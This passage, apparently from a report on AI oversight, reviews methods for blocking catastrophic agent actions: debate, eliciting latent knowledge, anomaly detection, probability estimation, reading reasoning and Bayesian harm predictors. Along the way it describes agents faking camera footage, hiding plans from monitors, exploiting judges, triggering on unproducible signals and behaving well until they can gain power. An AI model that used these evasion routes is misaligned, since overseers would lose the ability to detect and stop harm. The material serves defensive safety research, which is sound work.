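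Their theorem has two halves. An honest Alice can always win if she has a suitable argument. An honest Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low score on average, without needing much more computation than she uses. This rests on several assumptions:

- Alice can answer correctly every subclaim to which her argument might lead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this provability.
- The argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion.
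- Both a true answer and a false one have a proof that can be checked in reasonable time with the help of human judgment.
- Training reaches an equilibrium of the game.
- People judge the smallest claims correctly.

An argument is stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favorable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4. In contrast, a 100-step argument that fails if any step fails can have a ρ of 100.

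Stability affects only whether Alice can win when she is right. If she is right but all her arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them. It therefore errs toward rejection, as a default-deny blocker does, and likewise blocks some useful actions.

The assumption about proofs is a bigger obstacle for a blocker. In the hidden-message cases, which best support premise 3, a harmless action has no such proof, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an honest Alice can win.

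The guarantee is also an average over the questions used in training. If the assumptions hold almost always, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a margin the developers choose. With ε = 0.001, she is right at least 99.5% of the time, which still permits 50 mistakes in 10,000 actions. If only ten of those actions are catastrophic, she could be wrong about all ten. A smaller ε permits fewer mistakes, but Bob's computation grows with the square of 1/ε. It also grows with 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

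The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, whose definition of stability didn't support the proof. Nobody seems to have shown yet that debaters trained under these rules behave as the theorem predicts.

### Recent experiments with critics and debaters

Experiments have tested simpler forms of debate, with mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a version that a blocker could adopt almost unchanged. A strong model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure without the critic.

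They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. They scored the judges from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. The critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, including the one in which Claude Opus 4.6 debated before Opus 4.5. It made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected barely changed. For a blocker, that would mean fewer misses with almost no increase in false alarms.

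The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticism. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge checked far less often after hearing from the critic. Because both conditions failed in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which one matters more. An overseer could also check less after hearing from a critic, so adding one could do harm.

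In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single critique gave nearly the whole benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. This suits a blocker, which often has little time to decide. But the tasks had answers that a program could check, and the proposers were trying to answer correctly, so we can't infer from these results how well a critic does against an agent that is hiding something.

Debate has helped people judge harder-to-check questions, but not by enough for a blocker to rely on it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued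 for one of the answers instead, the share did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Reading a debate is evidently better than listening to one advocate. But an overseer who picks the correct one of two statements 57.6% of the time does only slightly better than chance. Initial accuracy was also low by design, because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Groups did better, reaching 65.3% when their votes were weighted.

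AI judges gained less from debate than the human participants did. On the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In most settings, debate didn't noticeably help the AI judges. These models already knew much more about the topics than the human participants did, so they had less to learn from a debate, and a persuasive wrong argument was more likely to talk them out of a correct answer.

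None of these debaters had been rewarded in training for persuading a particular judge. Carro and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment in which such training, with a weaker model as the judge, made the debaters more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also cite one in which debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. Whether debate training makes a veto more reliable probably depends on whether these benefits grow faster with ability than the debaters' exploitation of the judge.

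### Whether the supervising model can keep up with the planner

All of these helpers have to judge plans unlike any they were trained on, since nobody can carry out a catastrophic plan to collect data on it. Suppose a supervising model has learned to help people judge plans that play out within a day, and the agent then becomes able to plan years ahead. Skeptics doubt that the supervising model would notice if the agent proposed a plan that causes harm in its third year.

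Christiano replies that the agent has never carried out a three-year plan either. If it can plan that far ahead, it must have generalized from shorter tasks, perhaps by reasoning step by step or by making better predictions. He asks what would let the agent do this but not the supervising model. In the simplest version of his proposal, the two are parts of one neural network and learn from the same data, including the results of any experiments. One part learns to answer questions about what plans will do. The other learns to propose plans that people rate highly with the help of those answers.

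This is a good reply to the claim that supervision must fall behind as agents improve. It shows that the supervising model could have the knowledge it needs, but not that its answers will contain that knowledge. People decide which answers to reward, and they can be wrong about a three-year plan. If they reward a convincing "the grid will be fine", the supervising model may learn to predict what people will believe instead of what will happen to the grid. Christiano has said that his work focuses on this gap between what the planning part implicitly understands and what the supervising part reports.

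Skeptics also worry that the relevant knowledge won't all be inside one network. An agent that uses notes, software tools and other AI systems could be part of a larger system whose plan isn't represented anywhere. Christiano agrees that this is possible in principle. He would have the overseer judge each decision to use a tool or build a new system, including its effects on safety, and he doesn't see why those judgments should be harder than others. They may be harder when the danger comes only from many such decisions combined, as when 20 small cuts to a drug stock add up to a shortage.

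### Errors that related models share

Using one network for both jobs keeps the supervisor's knowledge close to the agent's, but it also makes the two likely to be wrong about the same things. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) raises this concern about AI agents that do safety research. Models with the same weights, training data or training process tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, ten research papers that each suggest a new system is safe can all be wrong if they rely on the same unproven assumption.

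Blind spots that AI reviewers share can make a blocker miss many more catastrophic actions. Suppose each of three reviewers overlooks 10% of catastrophic actions. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of these actions get past all three. If half of each reviewer's mistakes instead come from a blind spot common to all three, about 5% get past, or 50 times as many.

Shared errors do the most damage when several checks are supposed to back each other up, as with repeated runs of a weaker model or a panel of judges. They do less damage to a chain of stages, because a chain needs every stage to succeed. If each of ten stages fails 5% of the time, the chain fails less often when the stages fail together than when they fail independently.

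Bowkis and colleagues add that the remaining errors get harder to find, because training on human ratings removes only the mistakes that people can see. A person who double-checks the reviewers is also unlikely to catch the remaining errors if the reviewers were trained on human ratings.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and the errors that Bowkis and colleagues cite from current models are mostly easy to catch. The debate study by Carro and colleagues, which also tested panels of three to seven AI judges, gives the argument some indirect support. No way of combining the judges' answers significantly improved their accuracy, even as the panels grew. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In more varied panels, the reverse happened.

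The natural remedy is therefore to use reviewer models from different developers, trained on different data. These models may still share blind spots, because most developers train on much the same human writing and the same kinds of human ratings. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that debate and similar methods have no good way yet to combine uncertain judgments whose errors are correlated. If five AI reviewers judge an action safe, the overseer needs to know how often they are wrong together, which is hard to measure for catastrophes that nobody has recognized.

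## Reading the agent's own knowledge of what its action will do

Even with AI assistants, an overseer has to work out an action's consequences from the outside, but an agent that chose the action because of those consequences has already worked them out. Suppose an agent changes a power grid's software in order to cause a blackout next winter. A blocker that could read the agent's expectation of a blackout from its internals would stop the change, and its overseer would only need to know that blackouts are bad. Premise 1 would then fail, and the overseer would have the knowledge needed to solve the informed oversight problem.

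### SmartVault and its two possible reporters

The Alignment Research Center set out the problem in its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in December 2021. Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model uses but doesn't report. The center's example is SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the cameras will show. Another part searches for a series of actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

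Some plans look good because they keep the diamond in the vault, while others let a thief take it and put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor presumably has to keep track of the picture, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone. But it outputs only footage, which is the same in both cases.

The developers therefore train a reporter, a model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They want a direct translator, which answers according to what the predictor believes. They may instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.

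| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty vault | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

A blocker with a direct translator would stop the plan in the last row, but one with a human simulator would let it run, as would a blocker trained on the overseer's verdicts.

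### Why human labels cannot separate them

People can correctly label cases like those in the first two rows. Both reporters answer these cases correctly, so adding more of them to the training data would not favor either reporter.

Harder cases make the problem worse if they fool the labelers. Suppose the labelers were fooled in ten of 10,000 labeled examples. The direct translator disagrees with those ten labels and the human simulator disagrees with none, so training that rewards agreement with the labels favors the human simulator.

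Developers could stage some tampering and label it correctly, since they would know what happened. This helps with the tricks they can stage, but a reporter could fit those labels too by simulating a better-informed person, and it would still be wrong about tricks that nobody on the team could have devised. The Alignment Research Center considers it a key difficulty that developers lack sophisticated tampering attempts to train on.

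Training won't necessarily produce a human simulator. If the predictor already represents the diamond's location in a simple form, direct translation may be easier to learn than a model of human judgment. The earlier experiments on learning from weak or missing labels provide evidence for both outcomes. The center wants a method that works even when the human simulator is easier to learn, and nobody has found one.

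In 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one strategy that compares pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. But a reporter's answers can also depend on parts of the predictor's state that have nothing to do with the diamond. For example, a human simulator that reversed its answer whenever the predicted temperature was odd would also give different answers in some of these pairs.

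Even a good reporter might be unable to read an agent's knowledge from its weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs, and an agent's weights might be scrambled in the same way. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by one of its researchers, gives this as a reason to watch the whole training process and record each structure as it forms. If keeping that record took as much computation as the training itself, it would double the total computation, which the center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

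### Flagging an action that looks safe for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection asks for less than a direct translator. It doesn't have to establish what the agent believes, only whether an action looks safe for the same reason as usual. A former researcher at the center describes the plan in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Applied to the vault, it goes as follows:

1. Collect many cases in which the cameras show the diamond and tampering was impossible.
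2. Build an explanation of why the model's actions lead to that footage. In these cases, the explanation always depends on the diamond actually being there.
3. When the model proposes a new action, compare its internal activity with the explanation.
4. Block the action if the explanation no longer accounts for what the cameras will show.

The last step covers two kinds of failure. If the agent knows nobody is watching, it may steal the diamond openly, and the explanation then gives no reason to expect the diamond on camera. If it tampers with the cameras, the diamond appears on camera for a different reason. The method's main attraction is that detecting either kind requires no example of tampering in the training data.

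According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a program would use the explanation to reach a verdict. The explanation isn't meant for people to read, and it could be as large as the neural network and just as incomprehensible.

The center would use this method to repair a catastrophe detector that a smarter agent can fool. The developers first make the detector C robust enough that the agent can fool it only by deliberately working out how. They then build an explanation of why C normally finds the agent's actions safe, and an anomaly detector A that flags any action that passes C for an unusual reason. For a blocker, the rule would be:

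block the action if max{C, A} = 1

C stops the recognizable catastrophes, and A is supposed to stop those the agent designed to look acceptable. The center would also train the agent to minimize the average of this maximum.

The blocker allows only actions that look safe for a reason found in the trusted data, so it may also block good actions that work in a new way. The former researcher imagines a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond. The vault's AI system builds its own swarm and shoots the robots down, and the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. He expects false alarms even when a thief brings an unfamiliar drill, while others at the center expect them only in stranger cases. Nobody can settle this disagreement without a working algorithm.

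His other objection concerns an agent that behaves well in training because good behavior helps it gain power. If it later attacks because that now helps it gain power, it is arguably still acting for the usual reason. A narrow definition of "usual" would catch the attack but cause more false alarms, and a broad one would miss it. The agent may also have taken small harmful actions during training that nobody noticed, in which case the explanation would include them as normal behavior.

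The center often studies a simpler case to avoid arguing over what counts as an anomaly. Developers have trained a fast model to give the same answers as a slow, trusted model that can solve the task. An anomaly is then any input on which the two models would disagree, and the aim is to detect it without running the slow model.

This may be easier to define, but the former researcher doubts that it is much easier to do. A program could in principle choose a chess move by searching every possible continuation, although this would take far too long. A neural network often chooses the same move by recognizing patterns. He can't imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search, so he doesn't see how to explain why the two usually agree or detect when the network is about to play badly on purpose.

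In the newer account, the center's researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but for now developers can't build a blocker this way.

### Catching tampered measurements

Simpler methods exist for the narrower problem of detecting whether success is real when several measurements indicate it. Redwood Research built four text datasets for this problem in 2023. In some examples the desired outcome had occurred, while in others tampering made every measurement falsely indicate that it had. Redwood's techniques did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets but left considerable room for improvement. The datasets also came with correct answers, so people could understand all the tampering in them.

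One proposal from the center relies on half-finished tampering, which tends to leave a contradiction. If an agent plans to fake the pictures on two cameras and only half of the plan is carried out, one camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty vault. If an honest agent plans to protect the diamond by locking two doors and locks only one, a thief might get in, but both cameras would then show the same empty vault. Developers could therefore delete parts of a proposed plan, use the predictor to forecast what the cameras would show, and block the plan if any version produced contradictory footage.

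This takes some searching, since a plan with 30 steps has about a billion possible subsets (2³⁰). The former researcher is more concerned about cases in which the test gives the wrong answer. A dishonest agent could pass by hiring someone to tamper with both cameras, because deleting that one step would remove all the tampering. An honest agent could fail if it is defending both cameras from a thief who is trying to fake them, because deleting half of its defense leaves one camera fake and the other accurate.

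He still thinks experiments like these are promising, including ones that add noise to a model's internal activity to see whether evidence of deception appears. The contradiction test has a further limitation for a blocker, because it needs measurements that can contradict each other. An overseer can put ten cameras in a vault, but can't install sensors for a kind of harm that nobody has thought to measure.

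### Estimating how often the agent would trigger a detector

The center has put more of its recent effort into low probability estimation. Let M(*x*) be the agent's action in situation *x*, D a distribution of situations, and C a catastrophe detector that returns 1 for a catastrophe. The aim is to estimate:

p = Pr(C(M(*x*)) = 1), with *x* drawn from D

If C were fast enough, developers could run it on every action as a blocker. The center assumes that it is too slow or expensive for that, so developers would use it only before deployment. In 10,000 checks, they would probably see no catastrophes whether *p* was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. Yet a million actions would cause about ten catastrophes at the higher rate and have a one-in-a-million chance of causing any at the lower rate.

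Knowing how the system works can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose C returns 1 only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, and multiplying them gives *p* = 10⁻¹⁸. Observing a single catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

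Multiplying the probabilities gives an accurate estimate only if the properties are independent. *Low Probability Estimation* gives the example of an agent that acts catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. If each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts, independence gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But untrue prompts may well be unkind too. If one in 100 of the untrue prompts also had the other two properties, the true probability would be 2 in a million, which is 250,000 times higher.

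One way to estimate *p* for a whole network is to track how the distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. At each layer, the method approximates the distribution of the network's activity with a bell curve and uses that curve to calculate the next one. The curve at the output layer gives the estimated probability of a catastrophe. These approximations can lose important relationships between values. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the two results match. They always match, but a method that treats the results as independent coin flips estimates that they match half the time.

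Importance sampling is the main competing method. It draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event more common, then corrects for the change. For example, if the new distribution makes the inputs that trigger an event 10,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center reported that its own methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

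Importance sampling has improved since. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) cites work that changed a language model's internal activity to make harmful outputs more common. This reduced the number of samples needed to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 by a factor of 10 to 20. Such methods generally need some examples of the event, which may be impossible to find when an agent acts catastrophically only in response to a trigger that nobody can produce.

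### What the center achieved in 2026

The center's progress since then has been on much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies a basic type of neural network with random weights. Its method calculates the average activity at each layer, how the activities vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. It does this without running the network on any input.

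The rare-event tests used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. With about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error under 30%. Ordinary sampling with that budget would usually find no such events and return an estimate of zero. The method's advantage over sampling grew as the events became rarer, which is what a safety application needs.

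These networks were untrained, however, so they contained no plans or knowledge to find. The method relies on random weights and gets less accurate as layers are added. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training changes the weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimator after every step of training, so that it tracks whatever structure the network has learned. The center expects this to be much harder. The estimator would also have to handle real inputs instead of random numbers, and the center's researcher says the center has spent very little time on that problem.

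The former researcher, whose objections predate this result, doubts that the method can ever work for a real agent. As a test, he proposes giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimating how often it writes at least 100 words that end in "I want to kill you". The text could reach that ending in countless ways, and he can't see how anyone would add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web, the answer also depends on what is there.

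An agent could also wait to misbehave until it sees a signal that nobody can produce in advance. In one of Christiano's examples, the signal is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution of test inputs developers can construct gives those factors almost no probability. A correct estimate of *p* would then be close to zero, and training the agent to lower it would not remove the plan to misbehave.

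The center acknowledges this problem and replies that an estimate only has to reflect what the agent knows. If the agent expects the signal to come one day, the estimate should reflect that. But the former researcher points out that getting this expectation out of an agent that wants to hide it is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Even a perfect estimate covers only the catastrophes that C can detect, so low probability estimation doesn't affect the argument about unrecognizable catastrophes. The method can't produce a better detector, but combined with one it could help developers train agents that propose fewer catastrophes, which would weaken premise 4.

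### Reading what the agent writes

The easiest way to find out what an agent knows about its action is to read its written reasoning. Many agents work through a problem in ordinary language before they act, and a blocker can read this text together with the proposed action. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, wrote openly about what they were doing.

Reading an agent's written reasoning works best for catching plans that are too complicated for the agent to carry out without writing them down. An agent probably needs notes to carry out a long attack on a computer network, but it may not need them to write a single harmful line of code. Overseers therefore have good grounds to block an action when the reasoning is incriminating, but they shouldn't approve one just because the reasoning looks innocent.

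Training can make the reasoning less informative. If developers penalize an agent whenever it writes about tampering, it may learn to tamper without writing about it. The agent then resembles a human simulator, because it writes what its readers want to see. A blocker that reads the reasoning during training can have a similar effect even without a penalty, because harmful plans with innocent-looking reasoning still get through and earn reward. Developers can reduce this effect by keeping the blocker out of training, but then they lose its protection during training.

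OpenAI said in September 2026 that written reasoning had become a less dependable source of evidence in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

### When the agent does not know either

Reading an agent's knowledge cannot reveal a catastrophe that the agent itself doesn't foresee. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons sincerely believed the chemicals were safe, so reading their minds would not have exposed the danger. A direct translator for an AI agent that made the same kind of mistake would truthfully report that the agent expects no harm.

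Some agents may also take harmful actions without expecting any particular outcome. Suppose training rewards an agent for running a power grid cheaply, and it learns settings that save money but slowly wear out the transformers. The reward reinforced those settings because they saved money, and the agent may never have represented the wear. Anomaly detection wouldn't help if the agent used the same settings throughout the trusted data, because they would look safe for the same reason as in that data.

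In the earlier example of ten catastrophic proposals, the overseer failed to recognize two. If the agent planned the harm in one but didn't know the other was harmful, a blocker that read the agent's knowledge perfectly would stop only the first. To stop the second, it would need information about the harm from another source.

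## Estimating harm with a separate predictor

A separate model of the world could supply that information. The blocker would use this model, a harm predictor, to estimate how likely an action is to cause a specified harm. In the power grid example, the overseer would only have to name the harm, say a blackout affecting a million people, and set the highest acceptable probability. Premise 1 would then fail, because the overseer would no longer have to judge whether the action looks catastrophic.

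### Learning from outcomes

The most direct way to train a harm predictor is to show it what actions led to. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail this way for language-model agents. They start with a margin ℓ, a number that falls below zero when a failure occurs. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from then on:

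V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

Suppose a car is 30 meters from a wall. If the car comes no closer than 2 meters with the best steering, V is 2. If even the best steering ends in a crash, V is already negative. The guardrail estimates V for each proposed action. When the estimate isn't positive, the guardrail replaces the action with the one that has the highest estimate, so it needs no separate fallback.

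The researchers trained a small language model in simulators, where it could fail repeatedly. In the driving test, the model read a text description of the road and chose how to steer. Driving by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version that was given the exact positions of everything succeeded in 85.2%. The best general model tested without special training, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%.

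Pandya and colleagues made a comparison that bears directly on premise 1. They trained two other drivers by the same method but with different feedback. One learned from the outputs of the guardrail that was given exact positions and had been trained on outcomes. It succeeded in 81.9% of runs. The other learned from a language model's assessments of whether each action would keep the car safe, and succeeded in 44.4%.

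The outcome-trained guardrail still recognized only 56% of the actions from which it could not recover, because it overestimated its ability to avoid a crash. In the shopping test, it had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, but so did GPT-4o without special training.

### Harms that have never happened

Pandya and colleagues point out that their method needs simulators that reliably signal whether an outcome was safe, and many fields lack them. A driving simulator can include crashes because its designers know what causes them. A simulator of refrigerants written in 1930 would have left out the chemistry of the ozone layer, so chlorofluorocarbons would have passed its safety tests.

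The predictor can't learn to recognize a catastrophe from real outcomes if that catastrophe must never happen even once, because it would have no examples. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety. After *N* independent actions without a catastrophe, developers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*N*. Even three million safe actions would rule out only rates above about one in a million. The record also provides little evidence about actions unlike those the agent has already taken.

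People sometimes foresee harms that nobody has observed. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, 11 years before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica. They worked it out from what they knew about the chemicals and the atmosphere. A predictor could do the same if it learned theories from ordinary data and used them to calculate the risk of something new. But several theories may fit the data and imply different risks.

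### A committee of theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask how to limit the risk when nobody knows which theory is right. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but averaging everyone's estimates of the probability of harm may let the others outvote that member. Using the highest estimate avoids this, because the true probability can't be higher, whoever is right.

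Since real theories are not equally plausible, the predictor weights them by Bayes' rule. A theory τ has a prior probability P(τ) before any data come in. After the data D, its posterior probability is

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P_τ(D)

where P_τ(D) is the probability that the theory gave to the data. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm.

Suppose three theories about a power grid remain when an agent proposes a software change:

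| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm under the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| B | 25% | 1% | 0.0025 |
| C | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

The products add up to the average estimate, 4.8%. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product, which is C, so the blocker uses C's estimate of 90%. If the overseer accepts risks up to 5%, the blocker stops the change, whereas it would have allowed it using the average. If further data cut the posterior probability of C to 0.2%, C's product would fall to 0.0018. B would then be the cautious theory, and the blocker's estimate would drop to 1%.

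Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data, the cautious theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, provided the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero. The true theory eventually becomes more probable than any rival. A rival can then have a larger product of its own probability and the probability of harm it predicts only if it predicts a higher probability of harm.

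This bound doesn't give the amount of data needed. It also requires independent observations from a fixed source, whereas an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Finally, the candidate theories must make different predictions about the data. Theories that differ only about an action nobody has tried don't, and they matter most for a new kind of catastrophe.

### What the guarantee costs

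A second bound requires neither independence nor theories that make different predictions. The predictor lists the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. In the grid example, it keeps all three theories if α is 0.01, so the estimate is 90%. If α is 0.1, it drops C and the estimate is 1%.

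With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action, provided that

α < δ × P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the prior. The condition is needed because unlucky data can make the true theory look worse than it is. The chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ, so a small enough α keeps it on the list.

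Suppose the developers accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, so δ is 0.05. If the true theory has a prior of 0.2, α must be below 0.01. If its prior is one in a million, α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, and a theory with a posterior of one in 20 million can be enough to block an action. The true theory's prior may be even lower. One common kind of prior halves with each extra bit in the theory's description, so a 20-bit theory gets a prior of about one in a million. A useful theory of a power grid would need more than 20 bits. Since developers don't know which theory is true, they also have to guess how small α should be.

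A small α makes the blocker refuse more safe actions, because it puts more theories on the list and a prediction of serious harm from any one of them is enough to block an action. Suppose each theory independently predicts serious harm from one safe action in 1,000. The blocker then refuses about 1% of safe actions if the list has ten theories, and more than 99.99% if it has 10,000.

As with the pessimistic agent described earlier, data about other actions can't refute a theory that predicts disaster from an action nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution as an open problem and suggest the same remedy, a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior.

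### The exploding bandit

They tested the bounds in a small game with ten options. Each option has up to ten features, and a hidden list determines which features earn reward. Each payout also includes random noise. If a payout exceeds a limit, the game explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding options are also the most dangerous. Otherwise, an episode lasts up to 25 turns. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. For δ = 0.05, α therefore has to be below about 0.00005.

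The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail. When α was close to zero, the guardrail refused almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, the guardrail rarely refused anything and the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the theories. The guarantee requires a very small α, and the guardrail was nearly useless at such values even in this simple game.

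At larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem promises, but mostly for less dangerous actions. Its average was good even though it usually underestimated the risk of the actions that mattered most, those with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

Even perfect estimates didn't keep the agent safe when the threshold was too high. A comparison guardrail used the true theory to estimate harm and blocked any action with more than a 10% chance of an explosion. The agent still died often, because small risks add up. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. An agent that takes a million actions would need a limit of about one in 100 million per action to keep the total risk near 1%.

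### When the record of harm is wrong

A Bayesian predictor needs data about harm, so someone or something has to record when harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories about this record, one that it shows harm whenever harm has occurred and another that it shows harm whenever the recording system reports it. The theories make the same predictions while the recording system works, so no amount of data from that period can favor either. If the system fails, the data from the failure favor the theory about reports. SmartVault's developers had the same difficulty telling a direct translator from a human simulator.

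The cautious list is a partial remedy. If α is small enough, both theories very probably stay on the list until the recording system first fails. If tampering with the record also counts as harm under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

This doesn't help if the record is wrong for some other reason. Even without tampering, an overseer who reviews each action soon after it runs and records whether it did harm would record a catastrophe as harmless if they didn't recognize it. The predictor could then learn the overseer's blind spots, just as a learned blocker does. A record of physical outcomes, such as hours without power, is safer because nobody has to judge the action that caused them.

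Most of the other open problems concern computation. Nobody can calculate the posterior probability of every theory about the real world, or search all those theories for the most cautious one before each action. Developers would have to train a neural network to approximate both steps, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors, as the Road Runner agent exploited its blocker's errors.

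### Separating facts from claims

LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, is trying to build such a network as the core of a system called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the network the Predictor. It takes a statement with some context and returns a probability that the statement is true. Training pushes this probability toward the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset.

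The dataset marks each item as a fact or a claim. Facts include direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems. Nearly everything else is marked as a claim, with a record of who made it and when. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat that, while a model trained on the marked text would learn only that many people say it.

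The same distinction could keep a predictor from inheriting an overseer's blind spots. If an overseer labels a change to the grid's software "safe", a learned blocker treats that label as the right answer. The Predictor would treat it as a fact about what the overseer said and leave open whether the change is safe, since the overseer may not have considered cold weather. A Predictor that modeled both grids and overseers well could forecast both that the change would cause a blackout and that the overseer would approve it.

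For this to work, the Predictor has to learn what is true and not just what people say. Whenever someone makes a claim, the training method requires the system to consider the claim's truth as a possible explanation for why they made it. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to stand out because one fact can explain many claims. For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure, that explains hundreds of separate reports that it does.

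But if every expert shares a mistake, the Predictor can't detect it from their reports and would need other evidence. "The grid will be fine" could also come to mean "a well-informed engineer would say that the grid will be fine", which would make the Predictor a human simulator. Bengio and colleagues treat the expected meaning as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether the answers stay consistent when the question is rephrased. They acknowledge having only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

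### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor could also learn to make its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose. To prevent this, the training signal must not depend on what happens after the predictor answers. Developers must not even choose between two versions by how accurate their predictions were in use. They can still add those results to a new dataset for a later training run.

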